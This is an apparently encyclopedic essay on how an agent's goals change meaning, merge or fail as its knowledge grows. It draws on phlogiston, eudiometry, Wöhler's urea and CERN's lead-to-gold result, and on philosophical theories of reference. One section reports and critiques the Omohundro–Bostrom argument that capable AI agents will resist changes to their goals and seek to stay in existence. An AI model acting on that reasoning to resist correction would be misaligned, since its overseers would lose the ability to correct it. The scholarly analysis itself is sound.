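# How goals change meaning, merge or fail as an agent's knowledge grows

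## What can happen to a goal when knowledge grows

A goal describes a state of affairs that a person, an organisation or a machine acts to bring about. The description uses the concepts available when the goal is set, and those concepts can go out of date. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that there was an unseen planet inside Mercury's orbit, and observers searched for "Vulcan" for decades. Astronomers later concluded that no such planet exists, which made it hard to say what those observers had been looking for. Philosophers have long argued about what a word like "Vulcan" refers to. The problem is a practical one in artificial intelligence (AI), because a machine that keeps learning may replace the concepts its designers used to write its objective. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this situation an "ontological crisis".

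### Goals, utility functions, ontologies and reference

An agent, in de Blanc's usage, is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. A goal is a state of the agent whose content is a condition that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy. A gardener who wants her greenhouse to stay above ten degrees is in a mental state with that content. A thermostat's setting can have the same content without being a mental state. Nobody needs to have written the content down. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* that a system's builders may leave its goals implicit in an algorithm, and he argued that a system able to modify itself would have reason to work out what those goals are.

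Most agents want several things and can't have all of them. A utility function deals with this by giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Omohundro imagines a robot that plays both chess and checkers and has to weigh one against the other. Its utility function might give 3 for a win at chess and 1 for a win at checkers. Where the robot is unsure what an action $a$ will lead to, it multiplies the utility $u(o)$ of each outcome $o$ by the outcome's probability given that action, and adds up the results:

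$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

The sum is the action's expected utility. On the standard theory, an ideally rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. A yes-or-no goal is the simple case in which success has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0.

The outcomes in that sum come from the agent's ontology, the kinds of things and states that its model of the world contains. A chess robot's ontology might include pieces, squares, players and wins, but not weather. The ontology matters because a utility function's domain is the states of one particular ontology, so the function assigns no number to a state described in some other way.

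Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing in the world that it picks out. The British surveyors who wrote about "Peak XV" and the Tibetans who spoke of "Chomolungma" were referring to the same mountain, Everest, though nobody could have learned this from the words alone. An ontology is part of the agent's model, while reference connects the model to the world, and that connection can fail without any visible fault in the model. "Photograph Vulcan" was a well-formed goal for a nineteenth-century astronomer, but "Vulcan" is an empty term, meaning that it picks out nothing, since the planet does not exist.

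### New means, and mistaken terms

Most learning doesn't change an agent's goals. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If the robot believes that one opening wins 60% of its games and another 50%, and further study raises its estimate for the second to 70%, it will switch to the second. Its probability estimates have changed, but the utility it assigns to a win has not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same distinction between final goals, which an agent has for their own sake, and subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely revise as it gets new information. He adds that in formal models, under some idealising assumptions, such information never has negative value, because an agent can always do at least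 as well in expectation by deciding with it as without it.

Suppose the robot discovers that its strongest opponent is a committee of six weak players who vote on every move. The robot may know everything about the committee and still be unable to tell whether it has been beating a good player, because its utility function takes "good player" as an input and its designers never considered a player made of players. The robot has learned that a term in its goal was too coarse for the world it is in, which is a problem with the goal rather than with the probabilities. The guarantee about the value of information doesn't help here, because it compares two decisions on a single scale of utility, and the robot no longer has such a scale.

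People also learn things about their own goals. Bostrom remarks that we want our beliefs about our final goals to change as we get to know ourselves. A student who realises that she wanted her father's approval more than a medical degree has learned something about herself, without having to correct her concept of a medical degree.

What a discovery does to a goal can be anything from nothing at all to the loss of its object.

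| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| The goal is unchanged | A cook wants the soup hot, then learns that heat is the motion of molecules; the same pots count as hot. |
| It meets borderline cases | A warden has to protect every living thing on an island, and biologists find viruses there. |
| Its term splits into several | A collector wants the largest piece of jade in the world, and "jade" turns out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. |
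| Two goals merge | One team wants to send a probe to the Morning Star and another to the Evening Star; both are Venus. |
| Its term is empty | An astronomer wants to photograph Vulcan, and there is no Vulcan. |
| It is impossible | A geometer wants to square the circle with ruler and compasses; in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proves that nobody can. |
| It is already met | A fugitive wants to be over the border by dawn, and a better map shows that she crossed it yesterday. |

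The geometer and the fugitive have each learned a fact that settles the matter, and "circle" and "border" still mean what they always meant. The warden, the collector and the astronomer are worse off, because they can no longer assume that their goals refer to what they seemed to.

Which row applies depends on the goal's purpose as well as on the scientific discovery. When mineralogists separated jadeite from nephrite, a jeweller who wanted tough green stone that takes a polish could carry on as before. A museum that wanted one specimen of every mineral used in Chinese carving had a new item to buy. A collector who wants the largest piece of jade has a problem only if the largest piece of jadeite and the largest piece of nephrite are different stones and he can't decide whether both minerals count. Even then, he may never notice the problem if he already owns both stones.

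### Undefined, unattainable and trivially met

The bad cases leave an agent in quite different positions, and saying of them all that the goal has "stopped making sense" hides those differences.

A goal is undefined in some state of the world when there is no fact about whether that state achieves it. This differs from ignorance. If a probe is out of radio contact, its controllers don't know whether it has reached its target, but it either has or hasn't. With the committee of chess players, there may be no such fact to learn. A goal can also be undefined in some states and clear in others. For example, the warden's duty to the island's goats is still clear after viruses are discovered.

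De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the motion of atoms. Its builders then replace its physics with quantum theory, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. The agent now lacks a rule for translating its goal into the new physics, but somebody could supply one, since physicists went on measuring temperature after quantum theory arrived and quantum statistical mechanics defines it. The example therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than "there is no fact" about how the agent should evaluate the new states. A goal can be "undefined" because the agent has no rule yet for the new states, or because no amount of further knowledge would single out a correct rule. The example shows how easily the first could happen, but gives no evidence that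 the second is common.

Whether an unattainable goal has been achieved has a definite answer, which is always no. For example, Lindemann could prove that squaring the circle is impossible because we know exactly what squaring it would be.

A goal is trivially met when every available course of action satisfies it. Some goals are met vacuously. The safety officer's rule that no spacecraft may collide with Vulcan can't be broken, because Vulcan doesn't exist. The empty term that ruined the astronomer's goal of bringing something about makes this goal of preventing something trivial to meet, at least if one accepts that a sentence about Vulcan can be plainly true or false. The fugitive's case is milder. Her goal already holds, but only because of where she is, and she could still undo it by walking back.

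An agent that maximises expected utility can't complete the calculation if its goal is undefined in the states that matter, because some of the utilities are undefined too. If the agent is certain that its goal is unattainable, every action scores 0, and if it is certain that the goal holds whatever it does, every action scores 1. All actions tie in both cases, so an impossible goal and a trivial one both give the agent no guidance, although only the agent with the trivial goal gets what it wanted.

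An agent may keep pursuing a goal unless it is certain that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and it would continue for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants only perpetual motion, and gives it one chance in a billion, will use all its resources to pursue it.

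"Incoherent" can mean that a goal is undefined, or that its content contradicts itself, like wanting to be surprised by a party one has planned. A self-contradictory goal is a kind of unattainable goal. Bostrom notes that human goals can have inconsistent content, and that some people might want to modify their goals for that reason. In decision theory, the word usually applies to a set of preferences. Omohundro's traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Each preference is clear and each city is reachable, but no utility function fits, since Memphis would need a higher utility than itself. The traveller can drive in circles forever, spending fuel, and never end up better off by his own standards.

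New knowledge can produce this last fault in someone who had none before. Suppose an astronomer would rather observe the Morning Star than Mars, and Mars rather than the Evening Star. Her preferences are consistent until she learns that both stars are the planet Venus. She then prefers Venus to Mars and Mars to Venus, and has to give up at least one of these preferences.

### The argument for goal retention

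A well-known argument holds that a sufficiently capable agent will try to keep its final goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, concluded that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. In his talk, he said that an agent does best to "maximize your utility, not some other utility". His chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom's 2014 book argues similarly that if a superintelligent agent's desires change, it will be less likely to pursue its present ends, and so less likely to achieve them.

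Spelled out, the argument needs roughly these steps:

1. The agent has a final goal *G*, and *G* concerns the future.
2. The agent chooses actions by how much it expects them to further *G*.
3. In future the agent will act on whatever final goal it has then, so it will do more for *G* if that goal is still *G*.
4. Measured by *G*, protecting the goal costs less than losing it would.
5. So the agent will act now to prevent its final goal from changing.

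Published versions tend to leave out the fourth step. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the parallel argument about self-preservation with a single premise, that staying in existence would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals. The conclusion is that agents with such goals are likely to try to stay in existence. Gallow objects to this kind of inference in general. He writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he isn't at all likely to try to become one, given what he would have to sacrifice in the attempt.

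Bostrom and Omohundro, who originated the argument for goal preservation, both list exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or delete a part of its utility function that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth (Bostrom). A defeated military system might accept a partial rewrite to avoid destruction (Omohundro). In these cases the agent gives up some of *G* because that is the best available option by the standard of *G*. Some philosophers reject the argument more broadly. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author), for example, denies that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

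Even if all five steps are granted, the argument still assumes that *G* stands for the same content in each of the first four. The formal models build in this assumption. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) begins with a fixed, finite set of outcomes and a utility function that assigns each a number, and every decision ends in one of those outcomes. Gallow represents desires as a function over all the ways the world could be, as far as the agent is in a position to know. In models like these, the agent can learn that some outcomes are more or less likely, or rule some out, but it can't learn that the outcomes were described in the wrong terms. This is a sensible simplification for studying which means suit most goals, and neither author set out to model a change of ontology.

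A defender could reply that the outcomes are complete possible worlds, including worlds that nobody yet has the concepts to describe, so the utility function covers every case. This works formally, but it assumes that the agent's goal already assigns a number to every such world, and the example of the committee of chess players casts doubt on how it could. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) encounters a similar gap in arguments about power, because working out what would put an agent in a better position to achieve its goals requires knowing what the agent will count as satisfying them.

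The robot might also have to choose between two updates to its own software, one that would make it count the committee as a good player and one that wouldn't. Against ordinary grandmasters, the two successors may serve *G* equally well, so the argument gives the robot no reason to prefer either. *G* doesn't specify whether the committee counts as a good player, so the argument's third step can't be used to compare the successors in games against it. The argument therefore gives the robot good reason to resist the engineer's checkers patch but doesn't help it choose its own upgrade.

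An agent can't easily avoid improving its model of the world, either. Bostrom lists cognitive enhancement, along with goal-content integrity, among the things that agents with most goals have reason to pursue, and he expects them to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. A better model helps make an agent more capable, but it can also leave the old goal referring to nothing. Bostrom notes in a footnote that an agent that changes its ontology might change its "goal representation" to carry the old representation into the new ontology, and he cites de Blanc. Attaching an old goal to items in a new ontology is rebinding, and calling it a change of representation assumes that the goal itself stays the same. Sometimes it plainly does, as with the cook and the soup. When the old term has split in two, or never referred to anything, it is unclear whether there is still a fact about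 which new goal is the old one or whether the agent has to choose.

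## Historical cases: phlogiston, vital force and the making of gold

Between the 1770s and the 1940s, chemists changed their minds about what burning is, whether living things need a special force to make their substances, and whether one metal can turn into another. Each time, people had to decide what to do about goals they had described in the older terms.

### Phlogiston, fire air and oxygen

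Early in the eighteenth century, the German physician and chemist Georg Ernst Stahl developed the theory that everything combustible contains a substance called phlogiston. According to the theory, wood releases phlogiston when it burns, and a metal releases it when heated in air, leaving a powdery residue called calx. The theory explained smelting as the return of phlogiston to the calx when it is heated with charcoal, which was thought to be rich in phlogiston. Bycroft's *Air and social reform* adds that animals were thought to release phlogiston into the air as they breathed, and that air already containing a lot of it was thought to be harder to breathe.

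The phlogiston theory had trouble explaining why a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, since the metal had supposedly lost phlogiston. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier argued that the metal instead takes up part of the air. In his textbook of 1789, he described heating mercury in a closed volume of air for twelve days. Red calx formed on the mercury, and the air lost about a sixth of its volume. When he heated the calx more strongly, it turned back into mercury and gave off about as much gas as had disappeared. On his theory, burning is combination with this gas, so phlogiston is unnecessary. Lavoisier named the gas "oxygen", meaning acid-former, because he believed that all acids contain it. The name stayed in use even though some acids, such as hydrochloric acid, contain no oxygen.

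Two other chemists had already collected the gas under other names. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele made it in the early 1770s and called it "fire air". He thought it combined with phlogiston to form heat. In England, Joseph Priestley produced it in 1774 by heating the red calx of mercury and called it "dephlogisticated air". He thought it was air without its usual phlogiston, so it could absorb more phlogiston from a flame than ordinary air could. A chemist who wanted a jar of fire air and one who wanted a jar of dephlogisticated air wanted the same gas, though their theories described it differently.

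Chemists could see this without accepting Lavoisier's theory. Jungnickel and McCormmach (2016), in *Air and Water*, quote a 1783 paper by the English chemist Henry Cavendish, who still believed in phlogiston. Cavendish credits Scheele and Lavoisier with the view that common air is "a mixture of dephlogisticated and phlogisticated air", putting both men's results in Priestley's terms. Chemists could match their samples by experiment, for example by watching how brightly a candle burned in them, while still disagreeing about what the samples were.

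Goals about phlogiston itself did worse. Priestley and the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan thought that inflammable air, now called hydrogen, was pure phlogiston, so in the early 1780s someone who wanted to bottle phlogiston could believe he had done it. According to Lavoisier's theory, he had bottled hydrogen. Philosophers still dispute whether the word "phlogiston" referred to anything.

Cavendish's goal was only partly defined in terms of phlogiston. Air shrinks when things burn in it, and he wanted to find the cause of the shrinkage it undergoes "by all the various ways in which it is phlogisticated". He exploded inflammable air (hydrogen) with common air and found that the inflammable air and about a fifth of the common air had turned into dew, which he identified as water. He concluded that phlogistication always makes air shrink because it always produces water. As Jungnickel and McCormmach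 point out, this is false in general, because not everything that burns contains hydrogen. The question survived the change of theory, but the new answer was that air shrinks because oxygen combines with whatever is burning.

It is harder to say whether Cavendish discovered that water is a compound. His biographer George Wilson thought he did. The historian of chemistry William Brock reads him as holding that water is a simple substance, which becomes inflammable air when it gains phlogiston and dephlogisticated air when it loses phlogiston. Jungnickel and McCormmach doubt that anyone will ever know how important he considered the nature of water. His notes survive and his experiments are clear, but "water deprived of its phlogiston" has no exact equivalent in later chemistry.

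The smelters' goal survived the end of phlogiston theory. They heated ore with charcoal to get metal. On Stahl's theory the charcoal gave phlogiston to the ore, and on Lavoisier's it took oxygen away. Chemists even reversed their view of whether the ore or the metal was simpler, since Stahl thought metals were compounds and Lavoisier thought they were elements. Under both theories, smelters judged success by whether usable metal came out of the furnace. It is hardly surprising that their goal survived, since people had been smelting for thousands of years before Stahl, but it suggests why other goals failed. Smelters could recognise success without using the theory, while a chemist who set out to remove the phlogiston from a sample of air could not.

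### Good air and healthy air

Some aims failed in these years for reasons other than the change of theory. Eighteenth-century physicians had reason to want to measure air, because the old Hippocratic tradition in medicine traced diseases to seasons, winds and marshes. Golinski (2007), in *Sensibility and Climatic Pathology*, describes British doctors who recorded weather and illness side by side, hoping to find the connection. By the 1770s and 1780s, reformers wanted to improve the air of towns and buildings, so they needed a way to tell good air from bad.

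Priestley had offered a test for the "goodness" of air in 1772. He mixed a sample of air, over water, with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide), a gas he made by dissolving metals in nitric acid. Brown fumes formed and dissolved in the water, and the remaining gas took up less room than the two airs had before. The shrinkage was greater for air that could keep a candle burning or a mouse alive for longer, so Priestley could use it to rank samples. According to *The Reinvention of the Nitrous Gas Eudiometrical Test* (Grapí, 2020), he wanted greater precision and an end to the inconvenience of keeping mice. In terms of phlogiston, nitrous air passes its phlogiston to the sample, which makes the sample less springy, and a sample with little phlogiston of its own can absorb more. In modern terms, nitric oxide combines with oxygen and the product dissolves, but both explanations give the same ranking.

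The Italian physicist Marsilio Landriani built a version of the apparatus in 1775 and named it the "eudiometer", from a Greek word for clear weather. Three years later, Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Eudiometer* defined it as an instrument for testing the "salubrity" of air. That definition combined air's fitness for breathing in a closed jar with its power to keep a population healthy. Landriani toured Italy with his instrument and found bad air in every place reputed to have it. Tiberius Cavallo, who surveyed the field in 1781, concluded that Landriani was biased and his instrument inexact.

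Felice Fontana, who had designed a more reliable eudiometer, found that air differed very little from place to place, and blamed poor methods for the large differences that others reported. He also thought people were wrong to connect purity with health. In his view, the danger came from vapours the air carried, like "so many particles of arsenic swimming in the atmosphere".

Cavendish supplied the best measurements. In the second half of 1781 he tested air from nearly 60 days, in fair, wet and foggy weather, and compared London with Kensington, which was then outside the city. Jungnickel and McCormmach count at least 500 trials. He found no difference he could trust. His readings for outdoor air ranged from 1.068 to 1.100, while a mixture of three parts common air to one part phlogisticated air (nitrogen) gave about 0.81, so his instrument would have shown any large change in the air. He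 also kept bottles of air and tested them again on a later day. When his readings shifted between two days, the reading for the stored air shifted by about as much, which suggested that the cause was the procedure and not the weather. Chemists later converted his result into an oxygen content of 20.83%, close to the modern 20.95%, though that figure is more precise than he would have claimed. In 1784 he had a balloonist bring back samples from various heights, and these also hardly varied.

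A quantity that is the same in a sickly district and a healthy one can't explain why people fall ill in one of them. Cavendish acknowledged the test's limits himself, writing that it measured phlogistication "and that only". The eudiometer gave ordinary readings for the air of a privy and of a freshly painted room, because the impurities, though strong enough to smell, were far too slight for it to register.

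The chemical and medical meanings of "goodness" then separated. *Air and Odour* calls the eudiometer's use as a gauge of air quality a "short vogue", but chemists kept the instrument to analyse gases in general. Grapí reports that by 1805 John Dalton was treating 21% oxygen as an accepted fact. The medical aim passed to people with other methods, such as the physician Thomas Beddoes, whose Pneumatic Institute in Bristol opened in 1799. Stansfield's *Dr Thomas Beddoes and James Watt* describes his hope of showing there that inhaled gases could treat disease.

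Whether the goal itself split is debatable. A town physician could fairly be described as having only ever wanted healthy air, and as dropping oxygen content because it was a bad measure of it. This description fits Priestley less well, because he started from whether mice survived and candles burned, and his test did track that. He used "good air" to mean air fit to breathe, and he had no reason to say whether the term also covered health until somebody found air that scored well and still made people ill. People had to choose between the two meanings only after Fontana's and Cavendish's results.

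### Urea and the vital force

Many chemists of the early nineteenth century held that plants and animals make their substances with the help of a vital force. The Swedish chemist Jakob Berzelius wrote in 1837 that this force lay "entirely outside of the inorganic elements" and, unlike gravity, was not a property of matter. He also thought that the elements followed different laws in organic compounds than in minerals.

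In 1828, the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, from inorganic materials. Chemistry students usually hear that this refuted the idea of a vital force. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, argues that it did not, and that the story arose later.

In 1824 Wöhler combined cyanogen, a poisonous gas, with ammonia in water. This produced oxalic acid, which occurs naturally in rhubarb, and white crystals that he couldn't identify as urea until 1828. If the aim was to make one of life's substances without a living thing, he had already achieved it twice in 1824, but nobody counted either result as a success.

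The two products went uncounted for different reasons. Wöhler didn't know what the white crystals were until he identified them by analysis, but he knew that he had oxalic acid. Ramberg reports two explanations from other historians for the lack of interest in the acid. According to Theodor Benfey, it fitted easily into the scheme that chemists used for inorganic acids. According to John Brooke, chemists had no consistent definition of "organic substance" and probably didn't class the acid as one. If Brooke is right, no further experiment on the acid could have shown that the goal had been met, because chemists hadn't decided what the goal covered.

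It is also doubtful that Wöhler had this goal. He told Berzelius that he had been looking for a case in which the same elements, in the same proportions, formed two different substances. Theory predicted that cyanic acid and ammonia would form a salt, but he got urea, which isn't a salt. Ramberg thinks Wöhler probably had vitalism in mind when he wrote his paper, because he kept calling the urea "artificial", but the paper never mentions the vital force. Bernard Jaffe's popular history of 1931 turned him into a crusader who repeatedly tried to refute vitalism. Later writers seem to have attributed the goal to Wöhler, so this may not be a case of someone finding that their goal had already been met.

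People even disputed whether Wöhler's synthesis of urea had produced an organic substance from inorganic material. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was organic. Wöhler himself asked Berzelius whether the experiment counted, because preparing his cyanic acid and ammonia had always required some organic material. The chemist Douglas McKie denied in 1944 that it counted, for much the same reason. Other historians had already noted that Scheele had made both ingredients from truly inorganic sources. The argument continued into the 1960s, though by then nobody doubted what reaction had taken place.

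Ramberg's best evidence against the usual story comes from Berzelius. Wöhler told him about the synthesis in 1828, and he replied enthusiastically. Nine years later, Berzelius opened the organic part of his textbook with 26 pages on the difference between organic and inorganic matter, in which he still treated the vital force as real and didn't mention urea. The earliest published version of the story that Ramberg found dates from 1843, and it claims only that Wöhler had destroyed the old distinction between organic and inorganic substances. Vitalism was also more a family of beliefs than a single hypothesis, so someone could accept that a chemist might make urea and still hold that no chemist could make a kidney.

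Kinne-Saffran and Kinne (1999), however, write in *Vitalism and synthesis of urea* that the synthesis of urea significantly weakened the vitalist view of living cells, and IUPAC, the international chemists' union, has published a page that gives it a key role in the end of vitalism. It may well have made a difference in the long run, as one synthesis among many. But Berzelius's silence is better evidence than these later accounts of whether it changed chemists' minds at the time.

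Chemists eventually changed the definition of organic chemistry. In his 1854 textbook, Hermann Kolbe argued that the old boundary no longer held and redefined the field as the study of carbon compounds. After that, making an organic compound in a laboratory was no longer an achievement in itself. Chemists kept synthesising natural products, but now they did it to find out the compounds' structure. How a living body organises itself remained as hard to explain as before, with or without a vital force.

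### Lead into gold

Medieval alchemists wanted to turn lead into gold. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* suggests that the metals' similar density may have encouraged them, although gold is about 70% denser. The goal made sense while people thought metals were mixtures or compounds whose ingredients could be adjusted. Lavoisier listed both lead and gold as simple substances in 1789, and nineteenth-century chemists came to believe that atoms of one element never turn into those of another, which would make the alchemists' goal impossible.

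In the twentieth century, physicists found that one element can change into another after all. Some heavy elements do so by radioactive decay, and physicists learned to cause such changes themselves by bombarding atoms with neutrons or protons. An element is defined by the number of protons in its nucleus, and that number can change. In 1941 a group at Harvard made radioactive gold out of mercury.

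In May 2025 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that its ALICE experiment had measured the conversion of lead into gold. The Large Hadron Collider sends beams of lead nuclei past each other at nearly the speed of light. When two nuclei narrowly miss, the electromagnetic field of one acts on the other like a brief pulse of light and can knock protons and neutrons out of it. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so a lead nucleus becomes gold if it loses exactly three protons, whether or not it also loses neutrons.

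The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN = 5.02 TeV*, counted emitted protons to infer that lead nuclei had become gold. Detectors 112.5 metres from the collision point recorded the protons and neutrons. The paper gives the likelihood of each outcome as a cross section, measured in barns, which is larger for more frequent events.

| Protons lost (with at least one neutron) | Resulting element | Cross section in barns |
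|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lead | 157.5 ± 4.7 |
| 1 | Thallium | 40.4 ± 1.6 |
| 2 | Mercury | 16.8 ± 3.7 |
| 3 | Gold | 6.8 ± 2.2 |

The uncertainty on the figure for gold is about a third of its value. The second column depends on a computer model in which losing three protons nearly always leaves a gold nucleus, and the paper calls the gold nuclei "undetected". Two earlier CERN experiments at lower energy identified such nuclei directly, and their results for gold agree with the model. The inference looks sound, but the word "detects" in CERN's headline slightly overstates the result.

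The quantities are tiny. CERN puts the maximum rate at about 89,000 gold nuclei per second at the ALICE collision point. At that rate, making one gram would take roughly a billion years. During the collider's second run, from 2015 to 2018, its four main experiments together produced about 86 billion nuclei, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram. The gold does not accumulate, because the nuclei hit the beam pipe or other parts of the machine and break up almost at once.

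CERN says that the alchemists' dream has "technically" come true, but that their hopes of riches have not. Whether the dream has come true depends on what "gold" means in the old goal. If it means any nucleus with 79 protons, CERN has met the goal billions of times. But an alchemist would have recognised gold as a heavy yellow metal that doesn't tarnish. A bare nucleus that exists for a tiny fraction of a second has none of these properties, so he might reasonably say that CERN hasn't made any gold.

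Chemical methods still can't turn lead into gold. Physicists overturned only the broader claim that nothing can, which rested on the belief that atoms are permanent. No discovery about matter could upset Lindemann's proof that squaring the circle is impossible, but a verdict like the chemists' is only as reliable as the ontology behind it. An agent therefore needs to store such verdicts in a way that lets it revise them. If it gives transmutation a probability of exactly zero and learns only by Bayes' rule, no evidence will ever raise that probability. An agent that deletes a goal as impossible has a similar problem, because it will no longer have the goal if a later discovery shows that it can be achieved.

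### What chosen cases can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that an outcome is possible. Scheele and Priestley show that two goals can merge, and the alchemists show that an "impossible" goal can come back. But these cases don't show how common such outcomes are, because all of them are famous, and people tend to remember cases in which something dramatic happened.

The distortion could be large. Suppose a change of theory affects 1,000 aims and 10 of them fail. If historians describe all 10 failures but only 1 in 100 of the aims that survive, readers will find about 10 of each and may conclude that half of all aims fail, when the true figure is 1%. This section includes smelting only because it makes a useful contrast. Many dyers, brewers and glassmakers must have carried on through the same decades without anyone asking what had become of their goals.

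Retelling can also change what a case seems to show. Ramberg found that 30 of the 33 American textbooks he examined, published between 1922 and 1996, mentioned Wöhler and his urea. He attributes this partly to authors' borrowing from earlier textbooks and partly to the appeal of a founding event with a date. Marcelin Berthelot's syntheses often started more directly from the elements than Wöhler's did, yet chemists have treated them as mere confirmation. Ramberg acknowledges that his sample has limits, since textbooks have no central index, libraries throw old ones away, and the survival of a copy doesn't show that many people read it.

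A fair estimate of the danger would have to start from a list of aims drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. The proposals a scientific society received in 1770 might work, if a historian followed up every one. Such a list might also reveal forgotten failures, since many projects must have ended without a quarrel or a memorable experiment. So we can't be sure that famous cases exaggerate the danger, although we can't use them to measure it.

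## Philosophical accounts of what a superseded term refers to

Suppose a chemist in 1780 aims to produce "dephlogisticated air". He heats the red calx of mercury and fills a jar with the gas we call oxygen. Some years later he accepts Lavoisier's theory that air never contained any phlogiston to remove. Whether he achieved his aim in 1780 depends on what "dephlogisticated air" referred to when he used it, and philosophers have several incompatible accounts of how a word comes to refer to anything.

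### Definitions and near misses

According to description theories, a word refers to whatever fits the description its users associate with it. Stahl introduced phlogiston as the substance that leaves a body when it burns. No substance leaves in every case of burning, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing. "Dephlogisticated air" is short for something like "the result of removing all the phlogiston from air". Kitcher (1978) points out in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* that this phrase then seems to refer to nothing too, just like "the result of removing the philosopher's stone from air". On this account, the chemist failed because there was nothing for the phrase to refer to.

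A small change of wording reverses the conclusion. If he wanted "air with no phlogiston in it", he had achieved his aim before he began the experiment, because ordinary air has no phlogiston in it either.

The philosopher David Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, gave a more exact version of the description theory. Write a theory as one long sentence $T$, which contains some new terms $t_1, \dots, t_n$ among older words that everyone already understands. Put variables in place of the new terms. Any list of $n$ things that makes the resulting formula true "realizes" the theory, and the new terms name those things, provided that exactly one list does so:

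$$t_i = \text{the } i\text{th member of the only list } \langle x_1, \dots, x_n \rangle \text{ such that } T[x_1, \dots, x_n]$$

If no list realizes the theory, or if several do, the terms name nothing. Lewis's example of an unrealized theory is phlogiston theory. He says its terms still have a sense, as "Santa Claus" does, because we can say what they would name in a world where the theory was true. The aim of producing dephlogisticated air is therefore unattainable rather than undefined, since we know what it would take and that nobody can do it. This result depends on Lewis's choice of logic, in which a simple sentence containing an empty name is still true or false. On a rival treatment, which he traces to Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson, "this jar contains dephlogisticated air" is neither true nor false, and the aim is undefined.

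Lewis adds that if nothing fits a theory exactly but one list of things fits a slightly weaker or corrected version, we might want to say that the terms name those things. He thinks phlogiston theory "comes nowhere near being realized", but "dephlogisticated air" does better if we treat it as a name in its own right. By 1780 Priestley's followers believed that the gas comes from the red calx of mercury, that candles burn brightly in it, that mice live longer in it than in common air, and that it is air without phlogiston. Oxygen fits all of these beliefs except the last. If that is near enough, "dephlogisticated air" names oxygen, and the chemist succeeded.

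Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to settle which beliefs belong to a term's definition, but argues that this imprecision doesn't normally matter, because it is normally still clear what the term refers to. In special cases the imprecision does make the reference indeterminate, and scientists then need to refine the definition. "Dephlogisticated air" looks like one of these cases, because the term refers to nothing if its definition includes the clause about phlogiston, and to oxygen if it doesn't.

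### Meaning that depends on the whole theory

In the 1960s, the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that a scientific word gets its meaning from the theory it is part of, so people who adopt a new theory mean something different even when they keep the old words.

In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, Feyerabend (1962) examined the medieval concept of impetus. Medieval physicists thought a thrown stone keeps moving because the hand has put a force, the impetus, into it. Without air resistance or gravity, the impetus would stay constant, and the stone would move as Newton's first law predicts. Impetus also has the same numerical measure as momentum, mass times velocity. But impetus was supposed to cause the stone's motion, whereas momentum is a result of it. Nor can impetus be a Newtonian force, because the second law gives a force of zero for a stone moving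 at constant velocity. Feyerabend concluded that nothing in Newton's theory can express what "impetus" meant, and that such a change of theory involves a "complete replacement of the ontology".

By the same reasoning, our chemist can't say in Lavoisier's terms whether he succeeded in 1780. He has lost the concepts he used to frame his aim, but he hasn't failed at it. Feyerabend's own example suggests a limit to this. He describes a crude way to measure impetus by stopping the moving body in soft wax and looking at the effect. Someone whose goal was to throw a stone hard enough to make a dent of a certain depth could convert to Newton's physics without having to reconsider that goal.

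Kitcher objects that a change in what words refer to doesn't by itself stop people from understanding each other. If a perverse scientist systematically swapped his terms, his colleagues would be confused for a while and then learn to translate him. Kuhn and Feyerabend need the stronger claim that one side can't specify, in its own language, what the other side's words refer to. Kitcher finds no sign of such a failure in the debate over phlogiston, where Kirwan and the French chemists argued without communication problems. *Reference, natural kinds and elements* similarly notes that chemists could translate "dephlogisticated air" almost exactly into other names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" on its own had no equivalent in Lavoisier's terms.

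A follower of Kuhn could reply that matching two names for a gas isn't the same as translating them. Perhaps the chemist wanted the gas because he thought it would soak up phlogiston, and we can't restate that reason as a good one in Lavoisier's theory. This seems right, but it concerns why he had the aim, and we can still ask whether his jar of gas met it.

### Names given to samples

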